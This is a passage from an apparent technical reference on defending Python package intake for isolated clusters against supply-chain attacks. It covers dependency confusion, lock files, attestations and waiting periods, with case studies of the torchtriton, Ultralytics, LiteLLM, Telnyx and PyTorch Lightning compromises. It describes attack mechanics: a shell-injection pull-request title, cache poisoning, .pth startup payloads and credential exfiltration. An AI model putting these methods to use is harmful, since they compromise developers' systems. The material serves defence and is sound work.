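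Some reports, including one from LinuxSecurity, give the poisoned version as 3.0.0, but according to the commenters, 3.0.0 was an empty release that came later. Ducklin dates the harmless replacement to 08:38 UTC on 30 December and credits PyTorch with it. That is eight hours before PyTorch says it learned of the attack, so the uploader probably published it. The replacement would not have helped anyone whose nightly build required the exact poisoned version, which was still on PyPI when the commenters looked.

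### Birsan's experiment

This kind of attack, which security researchers call dependency confusion, gets a public package installed in place of a privately hosted one with the same name. It became widely known in February 2021 through an experiment by the researcher Alex Birsan. Bram.us' *Dependency Confusion* (2021) recounts that Birsan was reading a list of dependencies in one of PayPal's public projects and noticed packages that did not exist on npm. They were PayPal's own, kept on a private index. Birsan wondered what an installer would do if someone published packages with those names.

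Birsan tried it with npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the package index for Ruby. He breached 35 large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Tesla, and earned $130,000 in rewards for reporting flaws, according to Malwarebytes' *Researcher’s audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021).

Birsan needed only the names of companies' internal packages, which leaked easily. Pixel Envy's *Dependency Confusion Can Allow Malicious Packages to Insert Themselves Into Builds* quotes a passage explaining that companies' build tools often copied lists of internal dependencies into the scripts on their public websites. An isolated laboratory may also leak names, for instance by publishing research code that still imports an internal package. The name torchtriton didn't have to leak, because PyTorch listed it on a public index.

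### Keeping the indexes apart

The simplest remedy is to give pip only one index. The organisation runs a server that holds its private packages and passes on approved public ones, and sets `--index-url` to that server without any `--extra-index-url`. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks, lists the switch from `--extra-index-url` to `--index-url` among the fixes companies made after Birsan's experiment. The server, rather than pip, now determines whether a package comes from the private or public source, so its administrators must ensure that it never fetches a name from PyPI that already exists privately. PyTorch's own index now also offers common dependencies such as NumPy and Jinja2, so users can install from it alone.

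Sarahan objects that someone has to host such a server, and not every user can. That matters little on an isolated network, which usually needs an internal server anyway.

An organisation can also reserve its private names on PyPI by publishing an empty package under each, as PyTorch did for pytorch-triton. The placeholder's version number should be very low, so that pip prefers the real package. Reserved names help when the private index is unreachable, because pip then prints a warning and carries on with the other indexes, so whoever owns the name on PyPI supplies the package. But the organisation has to reserve every name, which makes its internal names public. PyPI might also refuse a name that is too generic. A proposal called PEP 752 would let organisations reserve a whole prefix instead.

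A third option is to rank the indexes. uv, a newer installer made by Astral, does this by default. According to Astral's *Package indexes*, uv checks the indexes in order and uses the first one that has the package, even if a later one offers a higher version. PyPI comes last unless the user changes this. A user can also tie a package to one index, for example torch to PyTorch's index, and mark that index as `explicit` so that uv takes no other package from it.

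Ranking alone protects a package name only while the private index has a package with that name. If an administrator deletes an internal package, or a researcher mistypes its name, uv looks for that name on PyPI. Ranking can also delay security fixes, because an old copy of a public package on the private index hides the newer version on PyPI. uv's `unsafe-best-match` setting imitates pip's behaviour.

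The remedies so far depend on users or organisations taking precautions. *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023) proposed changing the indexes and installers themselves. An installer that found the same name on two remote indexes would stop with an error unless it had evidence that both carried the same project. An index operator could provide this evidence by declaring that its copy "tracks" the one on PyPI. A project's owner could instead list all the places where the project is published, and the installer would accept the list only if all those places agreed. Under these rules, installing the PyTorch nightly would have failed with an error instead of fetching a stranger's code. However, anyone could interrupt other people's installations by registering a name, until those users specified which index to trust.

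As of February 2026, Python's developers had accepted PEP 708 only provisionally. To become final, it needs working versions in PyPI, at least one other index, and pip, where users would at first have to switch it on. The reason given in the *PEP 708* discussion on Python's forum was that the text only specifies how indexes can publish the information and does not require installers to use it. So an intake team should not count on it yet.

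A single controlled index is the best basis for an isolated network, since it works with every installer and leaves one place to check. Reserving package names adds protection for little effort where the names are not secret.

### Lock files and hashes

A lock file records the choice so that an installer doesn't have to make it again. It lists every package, including transitive dependencies, with an exact version and a hash of each file. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

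Python tools long used different lock file formats, but there is now a common one, `pylock.toml`. pip has been able to write it since version 25.1, released in 2025. The command `pip lock .` works out all the dependencies of the project in the current directory and writes the file (k-candidate, 2025). pip 26.1 can also install from it. Both features are experimental, and according to pip's documentation, a lock file is only guaranteed to be valid for the Python version and platform on which pip made it. A team that prepares packages for a Linux cluster should therefore not create the lock file on a Mac. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *How to install from a pylock.toml lockfile with pip* warns that, without the right option, pip can install packages that are not in the file.

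To see what a lock file changes, suppose that a laboratory has versions 1.2.0 and 1.3.0 of an internal package called clusterlog on its private index. A stranger learns the name and publishes their own clusterlog on PyPI, as versions 1.3.0 and 9.0.0. The laboratory's pip searches both indexes. The table shows what happens to each file under three kinds of request. The lock file in the last column was created before the attack and contains the hash of the laboratory's own 1.3.0.

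| File | Request for 1.0 or later | Request for exactly 1.3.0 | Lock file with hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2.0, private index | Acceptable, but older | Rejected | Rejected |
| 1.3.0, private index | Acceptable, but older | Tied | Installed |
| 1.3.0, PyPI | Acceptable, but older | Tied | Rejected: wrong hash |
| 9.0.0, PyPI | Installed | Rejected | Rejected |

The first request installs the stranger's version 9.0.0. Asking for an exact version rules out that file but leaves a tie between the two files numbered 1.3.0. The same kind of tie apparently occurred with torchtriton. Only the hash distinguishes the two files, so when the request includes it and the private index is down, pip reports an error instead of installing the stranger's file.

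Now suppose that the laboratory creates its lock file after the attack. `pip lock` chooses by the same rule as any other pip command, so it selects 9.0.0. The entry looks roughly like this, with the hash shortened:

```
[[packages]]
name = "clusterlog"
version = "9.0.0"

[[packages.wheels]]
name = "clusterlog-9.0.0-py3-none-any.whl"
url = "https://files.pythonhosted.org/.../clusterlog-9.0.0-py3-none-any.whl"
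hashes = { sha256 = "b41c..." }
```

Once a lock file records the hash of a stranger's file, every later installation checks the file against that hash and accepts it. The match shows only that the file is the one somebody chose, not that the choice was safe. A developer who locked the PyTorch nightly on 27 December 2022 would have pinned the poisoned torchtriton. Even PEP 708 would not catch the bad file later, because Stufft's recommended procedure accepts any file whose hash is listed, on the assumption that the installer checked the file's origin when it made the list.

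The entry's address is on files.pythonhosted.org, where PyPI keeps its files. This is a sign of the error, because an internal package should never come from there. A short script can check each file's address against a list of which index each package should come from. The laboratory should run the script every time it updates the lock file, since each update lets pip choose the indexes again.

Neither the script nor the hash helps if the right index serves a poisoned release under the package's real name, as PyPI did with LiteLLM. Attestations, which are signed statements of where a file was built, address part of that problem.

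### How the mistake crosses the air gap

`pip download` chooses packages the same way as `pip install`, so if the staging machine has an extra index, it can fetch the stranger's clusterlog, which then goes onto the drive with everything else. On the isolated side, pip has only the transferred files to install from, and they include no other clusterlog. The stranger's package has the right name and an acceptable version, and if the lock file came from the same staging machine, its hash matches too.

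An air gap can make the confusion more likely. Internal packages may exist only inside the isolated network, where the staging machine can't reach them. If a researcher gives the intake team a list of requirements that includes clusterlog, the staging machine will download the stranger's package from PyPI, whatever its version number, because it has no internal package to compare it with. Restricting the staging machine to one index or ranking the indexes doesn't help, because PyPI is the only index it can use. The team needs a list of internal package names that the staging machine is blocked from fetching.

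If a researcher then installs from the internal index and also points pip to the directory of transferred files, pip pools both sources and installs whichever of the two packages has the higher version. PEP 708 would not prevent this either, because it recommends that installers always allow local directories to be combined with an index.

A safer procedure is to create the lock file on a staging machine that matches the cluster, check the source address of every file it lists, and have pip on the isolated side reject any file whose hash is not listed. The hash check also detects files damaged or swapped in transit, provided that the lock file travels separately, because anyone who can alter the packages on a drive can also alter a lock file on it.

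In the discussion started by ivan_z2000, a commenter warned that organisations with their own copies of the nightly builds could keep installing the poisoned torchtriton after its removal from PyPI, and advised them to clear their caches and mirrors. The server on an isolated network receives no notice of a removal, so it keeps offering the file until staff delete it.

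## Checking who built and published a release

A lock file lets an intake team recognise a file it has already chosen, but a new release has a new hash, whether it was published by batchfeed's maintainers or by a thief with their password. To tell the two apart, the team needs evidence of where the file came from. Since late 2024, PyPI has published this evidence in attestations, which name the source repository and build pipeline behind a file.

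Attestations can expose an attacker who uploads a release from outside the project's pipeline, but not one who gets the pipeline to build the release. Attackers used both methods on Ultralytics in December 2024. In October 2026, someone took control of LiteLLM's pipeline, seven months after an earlier attack had led the project to rebuild it.

### How a pipeline signs a release

To let a pipeline publish on PyPI, a maintainer can store an API token, a long password for programs, in the pipeline's settings. The token works from any computer until someone revokes it, so a thief who copies it can publish releases without access to the pipeline.

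Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a temporary one. If batchfeed's maintainers use GitHub Actions, it works like this:

1. A maintainer registers on PyPI which repository may publish batchfeed, and which workflow in that repository. A workflow is a file of instructions for the pipeline.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues it a signed identity token that contains the names of the repository and the workflow.
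3. The workflow sends this token to PyPI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the names with the ones the maintainer registered.
4. If they match, PyPI returns an upload token that expires within minutes.

This protects the upload, but it gives users nothing to check afterwards. For that, the workflow also makes an attestation:

1. It creates a new pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one with which others can check the signature.
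2. It sends the public key and a GitHub identity token to Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software. Sigstore returns a short-lived certificate that links the key to that workflow in that repository.
3. It signs a statement containing the file's name and SHA-256 hash, and records the signature in Sigstore's public log. Anyone can read the log, and nobody can quietly remove an entry.
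4. It discards the private key and uploads the attestation together with the file. PyPI checks the attestation and publishes it.

No person signs anything. The signature shows that a particular workflow published a particular file, and the log shows when.

The software developer Simon Willison published a test release of a package called llm this way in 2024. Its attestation contained, in simplified form:

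```
file name:   llm-0.18a0-py3-none-any.whl
SHA-256:     dde9899583172e64...
repository:  simonw/llm
workflow:    publish.yml
```

To use this, an installer would have to check that the certificate comes from Sigstore, that the signature matches the certificate and is in the log, and that the downloaded file has the stated hash. A program can do this without any prior information about the package. But it also needs the name of the expected repository, which for llm is `simonw/llm`, because a stranger who publishes a lookalike package from their own repository also gets an attestation with a valid signature.

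A `pylock.toml` file has an optional field for the expected repository and workflow. A team can fill it in when it first admits a package and check every update against it. As with hashes, this only helps if the first entry was right.

### The two attacks on Ultralytics

Ultralytics was already using trusted publishing when the attack began. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* identifies four malicious releases: first 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, then 8.3.45 and 8.3.46. The attacker exploited a weakness in the project's GitHub workflows and did not need a flaw in PyPI.

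*A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (Valsorda, 2025) traces the first break-in to a workflow trigger called `pull_request_target`. A pull request is a proposal to change a project's code, and almost anyone can submit one to a public repository. Many projects run a workflow on each pull request, for example to test it. GitHub normally gives such a workflow few permissions, since the code comes from a stranger. With `pull_request_target`, the workflow runs with the project's own permissions. As a precaution, it loads the project's existing code instead of the stranger's, but it may still handle text the stranger wrote, such as the pull request's title.

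That was enough at Ultralytics, because the workflow was open to shell injection. This flaw arises when a program pastes someone else's text into a command. Suppose that a workflow announces each pull request with this line, in which GitHub replaces TITLE with the real title:

```
echo "New proposal: TITLE"
```

Someone now submits a pull request with the title `hello"; whoami; echo "`. The quotation mark after "hello" ends the text early, so the computer prints "New proposal: hello" and then runs `whoami`, which only prints a user name. An attacker would instead use a command that downloads and runs a program.

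The attacker could now run code in one of Ultralytics' workflows, but a different workflow published the releases. The two workflows shared a GitHub Actions cache, which stores files for later runs to reuse. The attacker put altered files in the cache, and the publishing workflow used them when it built versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, which contained a cryptocurrency miner. Someone reading the source code in the repository would not have found the miner.

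Limiting a workflow's permissions does not reliably prevent this. Valsorda found that GitHub lets even a workflow with read-only permissions write to the shared cache, unless it runs under the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, and saw no robust fix within GitHub's system. PyPI advises projects not to use shared caches when they build releases.

The attestations of 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 were valid because the project's real workflow had built and published both. A user who checked them would have found the right repository and workflow, and would still have installed the miner. The attestations did help the investigators. According to PyPI, they and Sigstore's log showed that nobody had uploaded the files with a stolen token, so the malicious code had to come from the source repository or the build. The investigators then found the poisoned cache.

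The attacker published versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 with a PyPI API token that the project no longer needed. The token was possibly left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing, but nobody had revoked it and the workflow could still read it. Neither release had attestations or matching activity in the source repository. A user who expected an attestation from Ultralytics could have rejected both releases for lacking one. Installers did not check for expected attestations at the time, and PyPI expected such attacks to become less effective once they did.

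PyPI lets a project keep API tokens alongside trusted publishing because some build services do not support the newer method. But a token is probably unnecessary if the project keeps publishing without ever using it, and PyPI planned to help maintainers notice this.

### LiteLLM 1.107.0

Many organisations run LiteLLM as a shared gateway to more than 100 language-model services. The gateway keeps the keys for all those services in one database, which makes it attractive to thieves.

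In March 2026 an attacker uploaded poisoned LiteLLM releases to PyPI, bypassing the official pipeline, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The project then rebuilt its release process. A summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (9bow, 2026), lists the changes: a separate repository for releases, trusted publishing on PyPI, signatures on container images (ready-to-run copies of the software), and, on one registry, image labels that nobody can move to another file. But on 21 October 2026 the new pipeline published a poisoned release.

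*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the project's final account of how this happened. It replaces LiteLLM's earlier theory, which some news reports repeated, that the attacker found login tokens in the logs of an exposed server.

The incident began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system that ran AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

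The agents in that system proposed code changes on GitHub, so the system held a GitHub token. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation. It should have had narrow permissions and belonged to an account made for the purpose. On 10 October the attacker used the old master key to enter the system and took the token. GitHub treats such a token as already past two-factor authentication, so the attacker did not have to confirm sensitive actions with a second device.

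The attacker used the owner's access to add workflows to internal repositories. These workflows collected every secret the pipelines could read, including the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights.

The next target was the release repository, whose workflow fetches LiteLLM's source code, builds it and publishes the result. The attacker proposed a change that would make the workflow fetch the code from somewhere else, but could not get the required approval. So the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the repository's restrictions and pushed the change directly. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the new source was a repository called `Berri-AI/litellm`, which differs from the real one, `BerriAI/litellm`, only by a hyphen.

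LiteLLM's approval rule should still have been an obstacle to the attacker. Normally, an engineer starts a release and a special account, which works only from a physical device in the company's office, approves it. But LiteLLM had relaxed the rule earlier that week to get bug fixes out faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

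Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the approval rule even if it had not been relaxed. An approval rule that an administrator can switch off does not protect a project from someone who has taken over the administrator's account. Jensen and Wang think the attacker used separate identities to attract less attention in the logs.

The release appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and it was off PyPI by 13:23. The poisoned container images stayed up until 14:20 because the people with access to that registry were asleep. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. That figure includes automatic downloads by mirrors and build pipelines, so the number of infected computers is unknown.

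The payload was three files that pip placed in site-packages. One was a `.pth` file with a single line, `import cook`, and another was a `sitecustomize.py`, so the release used both startup routes described earlier. The payload collected passwords, cloud credentials, the keys in LiteLLM's database and the settings of AI coding tools. It sent them to litellm.dev, a domain the attacker had registered eight days earlier and LiteLLM does not own. Unlike the malware in the PyTorch attack, it encrypted the data so that nobody who recorded the traffic could read it. A background process also checked for new commands every hour. According to Martin, within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

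### What the signature on 1.107.0 was worth

LiteLLM wrote in a later post that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious release. Cornelißen concludes that the release's signature and origin therefore looked correct. The design of PyPI's attestations supports this, because an attestation names the workflow that published the file but not the other repositories from which that workflow fetched code. Here the workflow was LiteLLM's genuine one, in its genuine release repository, so an attestation made in this run would have passed the comparison described above even though the code came from the attacker's lookalike.

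Trusted publishing had worked as intended. There was no stored PyPI token to steal, so the attacker had to go through GitHub. But trusted publishing also gives whoever controls a project's GitHub accounts control over its releases, and the files they publish carry a signature that makes them look trustworthy.

LiteLLM has since replaced the stored key it used to sign container images. From November 2026 it signs releases with temporary keys, much like those used for PyPI's attestations. This is an improvement because a thief can no longer copy the signing key. In October, however, the attacker did not need to copy a key because the pipeline did the signing.

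Comparing the release with the public source code did expose the attack. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, describes how the security company SafeDep checked every file in the source distribution against the repository's history. The release did not match the commit that LiteLLM had labelled v1.107.0, which even gave its own version number as 1.108.0. It matched a commit made about two hours later, except for five edited files. Four of the edits were harmless, and legitimate LiteLLM releases have them too. The fifth was one extra line in `pyproject.toml`:

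```
data = "cook"
```

This line made the build tool copy a folder called `cook`, which contained the three malicious files, into every wheel. The source distribution did not include the folder, so someone who inspected only that distribution would have seen one unfamiliar setting and none of the malicious code.

The four harmless edits make such comparisons harder to automate. A rule that rejects every difference from the repository would also reject any genuine release that differs, so someone has to learn which differences are normal for each package. An independent rebuild from source is a stricter form of the same check.

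### How attackers usually get in

Attackers compromised Ultralytics and LiteLLM by familiar methods. Valsorda, a professional open-source maintainer, tried to collect every compromise of an open-source project from 2024 and 2025 and looked at how each attacker first gained access. The survey has 18 entries, some covering several linked projects.

It leaves out packages that were malicious from the start, such as those with misspelled names, and attacks on applications that no other software depends on. It also leaves out attacks that exploit how installers choose packages, such as dependency confusion. In the remaining cases, an attacker gained control of a project that people already relied on.

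| How the attacker first got in | Confirmed | Uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing: tricking a maintainer into giving up a login | 5 | 0 | num2words, a Python package |
| Workflows that run with high permissions on a stranger's input | 5 | 0 | Ultralytics |
| Theft of a long-lived token or password | 2 | 3 | Shai-Hulud |
| The owner handed over control | 2 | 1 | xz |
| Posing as Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updater | 1 | 0 | Kong Ingress Controller |
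| Taking over an expired domain or abandoned user name | 1 | 0 | MavenGate |

The numbers add up to 20 because two entries are each listed under two causes. Older summaries give different counts because Valsorda corrected the cause listed for tj-actions, a set of widely used GitHub workflow components, in April 2026. The entry had listed a handover of control and now lists an unsafe workflow.

Eighteen cases are too few for percentages, and the survey could include only attacks that someone had discovered and written about. Even so, few of these attackers needed a sophisticated way in. The phishing succeeded against technically skilled people, including one who used six-digit login codes. Valsorda recommends passkeys, which work only on the genuine website, and advises projects to stop using `pull_request_target`.

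Long-lived tokens matter more than their row in the table suggests. In all five cases that began with an unsafe workflow, Valsorda lists the theft of such a token as a contributing factor. After getting in through the workflow, the attacker used the token to stay or to reach something more valuable. Trusted publishing can remove the need for package-index tokens. GitHub tokens are harder to do without, as Valsorda notes, and a year later one of them gave an attacker access to LiteLLM's pipeline.

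How much attestations help depends on how the attacker gained access. If an attacker phishes a maintainer's PyPI login and uploads a file directly, the attestation is missing. The attacker could also register their own repository as a trusted publisher, but then the attestation names the wrong repository. If the attacker has become a maintainer, as happened with xz, they can run the project's real pipeline and produce an attestation that names the right repository.

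Such attacks have continued since the survey. According to LiteLLM, the security company Aikido discovered malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages on 11 May 2026. One of the two PyPI packages was mistralai, the Python library for calling the AI developer Mistral's models.

### Using attestations at intake

Although an intake team cannot make batchfeed's maintainers use passkeys, it can record how each package normally reaches PyPI and stop the intake when a new release gets there a different way. The table applies this rule to the four sets of poisoned releases.

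| Releases | How the attacker published them | Attestation | Outcome of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Poisoned the cache of the real pipeline | Valid | Admitted |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | Used an old PyPI token | Missing | Stopped |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Uploaded straight to PyPI | None to expect, since the project adopted trusted publishing only afterwards | Admitted |
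| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Redirected the real pipeline | Would name the genuine workflow | Admitted |

These four attacks are unusually well documented and hit prominent projects, so the check's one success among them is not a fair measure of how well it works. The check is also easy to run, and it forces an attacker to break into a pipeline, which takes more work than using a stolen password and leaves more traces. Passing it should be required for admission, always alongside other conditions.

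A team could go further and refuse every package without an attestation, but that would exclude many honest projects, because attestations are optional on PyPI and some build services cannot produce them. A separate rule for each package makes more sense. Once batchfeed has published with attestations, a later release without one needs an explanation. The maintainers may have changed their build service, and the team can ask them through a channel the attacker does not control.

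Willison describes a website, *Are we PEP 740 yet?*, that tracks attestations among the 360 most downloaded packages on PyPI. PEP 740 is the proposal that introduced them. The site reads PyPI's machine-readable list of each project's files, and a short script on the staging machine can do the same for every package in a lock file, including transitive dependencies.

The staging machine is the natural place for the full check, since it can reach both PyPI and Sigstore. But a payload that ran on that machine could falsify the result, so it is worth repeating the check on the isolated side. The repeat check needs no connection, because the attestation includes the certificate, the signature and proof of the entry in Sigstore's log. Besides the attestation, the checking program needs only a trusted copy of Sigstore's public keys. The certificate will have expired by then, but the check still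 works because the log entry shows that the workflow signed the file while the certificate was valid.

PyPI stores attestations separately from packages, and `pip download` saves only the wheel, so the team has to download the attestations and carry them across in a separate step. Sigstore's keys also change from time to time, and an old copy on the isolated side may not verify newer releases. The team should bring in updated keys separately from the packages, as it does with the lock file.

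## Waiting before taking in a new release

LiteLLM 1.107.0 came from the project's genuine pipeline, so it would probably have passed a check of its origin. But it stayed on PyPI for less than two hours, so a team that waited at least a day before taking in new releases would never have downloaded it. Developers call this rule a waiting period, or dependency cooldown, and it relies on someone else discovering the payload first.

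Interest in waiting periods grew sharply in March 2026, when a chain of thefts that began with a security scanner reached LiteLLM and the telephone-services library Telnyx.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security, searches software for known flaws. Many projects run it in their build pipelines, where it can often read the same passwords and tokens as the other steps. On 19 March 2026, attackers who called themselves TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a poisoned version, Trivy 0.69.4. According to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), they also moved 76 of the 77 tags on Trivy's GitHub component. A tag names one state of a repository's code, but whoever controls the repository can point it at different code. Projects that requested an old version by one of those tags therefore got the malicious one. BoostSecurity's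 *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) traces the break-in to an automated account called aqua-bot.

The payload copied secrets from the pipelines' memory and files, and the attackers used those secrets to break into other projects. Within four days they had released a worm on npm and poisoned tools from Checkmarx, another security company. One of their servers hosted a script that wiped machines whose time zone and language settings looked Iranian.

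LiteLLM also ran Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses in the project's pipeline: it fetched Trivy without fixing a version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held permanent tokens for publishing to PyPI, which the poisoned scanner could read. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) instead attributes the compromise to a movable reference to Trivy's GitHub component, although Dholakia and Jaff write that everything ran on a different service, CircleCI. In both accounts, the pipeline accepted whatever code was currently published as Trivy. This matters to an intake team because a scanner on the staging machine is also outside software, and it handles every package waiting for transfer.

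### The two poisoned versions and the bug that exposed them

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI on 24 March at 10:39 UTC, and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. In 1.82.7 the payload was in `proxy_server.py`, part of LiteLLM's gateway, and ran only when a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 also contained `litellm_init.pth`, which ran the payload whenever Python started in an environment where that version was installed.

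The malware collected SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, environment variables, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets, encrypted them, and sent them to models.litellm.cloud, a domain LiteLLM does not own. It then tried to install a program that regularly checked another server for new code to run. If it found a suitable token for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many machines, it tried to spread to every machine in the cluster.

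Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, found it by accident. McMahon's code editor started a plugin that depended on LiteLLM without fixing a version, and at 10:58 it downloaded version 1.82.8, which had been released six minutes earlier. The `.pth` file started a second Python process to run the payload. That process read the same file and started a third, and so on, until about 11,000 processes brought the laptop to a halt.

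FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) documents what followed. McMahon forced a restart at 11:09 and investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which first diagnosed a harmless runaway loop, possibly in its own tools. By 11:40 they had found the malicious file. At 11:58 McMahon confirmed with a fresh download that PyPI was still offering it, and wrote to PyPI's security team.

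The endless loop was a mistake by the attackers. According to InfoQ (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy remarked that the malware would have gone unnoticed for much longer without it. Version 1.82.8 could not have sent anything out of an air-gapped cluster, but its loop could still have crashed any machine there that started Python in the affected environment.

### How many installations took the newest version

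PyPI's incident report on LiteLLM and Telnyx puts the first warning 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which matches the time of McMahon's message. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM, meaning it stopped offering the package, after 2 hours 32 minutes. By then installers had downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times.

PyPI used this figure to estimate how many installations take the newest release automatically. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute:

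expected installs in 152 minutes: 1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000

share that took a poisoned version: 119,000 ÷ 258,000 ≈ 46%

The share is 53% at 15 million installs a week and 39% at 20 million, so PyPI gives a range of about 40 to 50%. The estimate assumes a steady install rate around the clock. The attack happened on a Tuesday during European working hours, when the usual rate may well be higher than the weekly average. If so, the true share was lower.

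A much smaller figure, 46,996 downloads, also circulated. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Daniel Hnyk took it from PyPI's public download records, counting only the 46 minutes the releases were supposedly online. LiteLLM's own statement gives a similar window of about 40 minutes. Both windows are too short, since McMahon could still download the file 79 minutes after the first upload. The two download counts are otherwise reasonably consistent, at about 1,020 downloads a minute for Hnyk's and about 780 for PyPI's.

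Neither figure is a count of victims, because one build pipeline can download the same release many times. Many of the people affected had not chosen to install LiteLLM, but used another package that depended on it. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* found 2,337 such packages on PyPI, and 88% of them had version requirements that allowed the poisoned releases. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because that image pins each dependency to a specific version.

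### Telnyx and PyTorch Lightning

On 27 March the same attackers published two poisoned releases of Telnyx, 4.87.1 and 4.87.2. When a program imported the package, it downloaded a sound file with the payload hidden inside. PyPI received the first report after 1 hour 45 minutes and quarantined the package after 3 hours 42 minutes. The quarantine was automatic this time, because PyPI's system gives extra weight to reports from trusted researchers.

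PyTorch Lightning, the training library published as lightning, was compromised next, with two poisoned releases, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, appearing 13 minutes apart on 30 April. According to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026), the payload searched for cloud and GitHub credentials and used stolen tokens to publish infected versions of other packages. The second release contained the same payload with small changes to the code that loaded it, apparently to get past scanners that had flagged the first. The maintainers published a warning the same day. Their advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), was last updated on 12 May and gives no cause for the compromise.

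Isolation would have weakened both attacks. On an isolated cluster, the sound file would never have arrived, and the lightning payload could not have downloaded Bun, a program it needed, if the machine had no copy.

### How pip and uv apply a waiting period

William Woodruff, a security engineer, argued for waiting periods in November 2025. Woodruff looked at ten attacks and found that in eight of them the attackers had less than a week before someone stopped them (summarised in Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*). *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Renovate, a program that proposes updates to a project's dependencies. Renovate introduced a delay in 2019 because npm let authors withdraw a release within 72 hours, which could break the builds of anyone who had already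 adopted it.

Since 2022, PyPI's index has listed the upload time of every file. An installer with a waiting period ignores any file uploaded after a cutoff and chooses among the rest as usual. It applies this rule to every package it looks up, including transitive dependencies.

uv has accepted a length of time as well as a fixed date since December 2025. pip introduced fixed dates in version 26.0, in January 2026, and numbers of days in version 26.1, in April. These settings impose a wait of 14 days:

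```
# pip.conf
[global]
uploaded-prior-to = P14D

# pyproject.toml, for uv
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "P14D"
```

Willison tested pip's version three days after publishing release 0.31 of llm. With a wait of four days, pip installed 0.30.

A fixed cutoff date makes pip choose from the same files months later, so an intake team that records the date for each transfer can repeat the selection and check it.

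The filter can fail on a staging machine for several reasons. PyPI's example puts the setting under `[install]`, which `pip download` does not read. Under `[global]`, it applies to both `pip install` and `pip download`. If the staging machine fetches packages through another index server, the upload times may be missing. Ashley, a user of the index server ProGet, reported on its maker's forum that ProGet listed upload times only for packages it had already fetched. Files in a transferred directory have no upload times either, so the wait has to come before the transfer. A team can also download a release at once and hold it on the staging machine for two weeks, but it must then check that PyPI has not withdrawn the release before admitting it.

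Few projects used waiting periods before toolmakers made them the default. Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 popular GitHub projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's automatic updater. By the end of April 2026, ten months after Dependabot began offering a wait, only 135 had adopted one, usually of seven days. GitHub made a three-day wait the default in July (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026).

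### Why PyPI closed old releases

Until July 2026, a project could add files to a PyPI release of any age. Suppose batchfeed 1.4.0 had been out for a year, only as a source distribution. Someone with a stolen publishing token could have added a poisoned wheel, and pip would have preferred the wheel. pip's waiting period, which is based on each file's age, would have delayed the wheel, but a team that checked only the release date would have trusted it immediately.

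PyPI now rejects new files for releases older than 14 days. Its staff know of no attack that used this route, and suppose that attackers had not noticed it. They had discussed such a limit since January 2024, but some projects relied on the old behaviour to add wheels for new versions of Python. According to figures posted in *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a discussion on Python's forum, 1,295 projects had added files to releases more than 14 days old in about a year. The attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx revived the debate. PyPI's staff then checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found that only 56 had published a wheel for Python 3.14 that late, so the disruption seemed acceptable.

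The 14-day limit on adding files to a release does not stop a thief from publishing a new release. It does help an intake team that waits longer than 14 days, because nobody can then add files to the release the team is choosing from.

### Which waits would have kept the payloads out

The table compares three possible waiting periods with how long each incident in this reference went undiscovered. "Yes" means someone had discovered the payload before the wait ended. For xz, the times run until public disclosure.

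| Release | Published | Time to discovery | 3 days | 14 days | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | 25 December 2022 | About 5 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| xz 5.6.0 | 24 February 2024 | 34 days | No | No | No |
| xz 5.6.1 | 9 March 2024 | 20 days | No | No | Yes |
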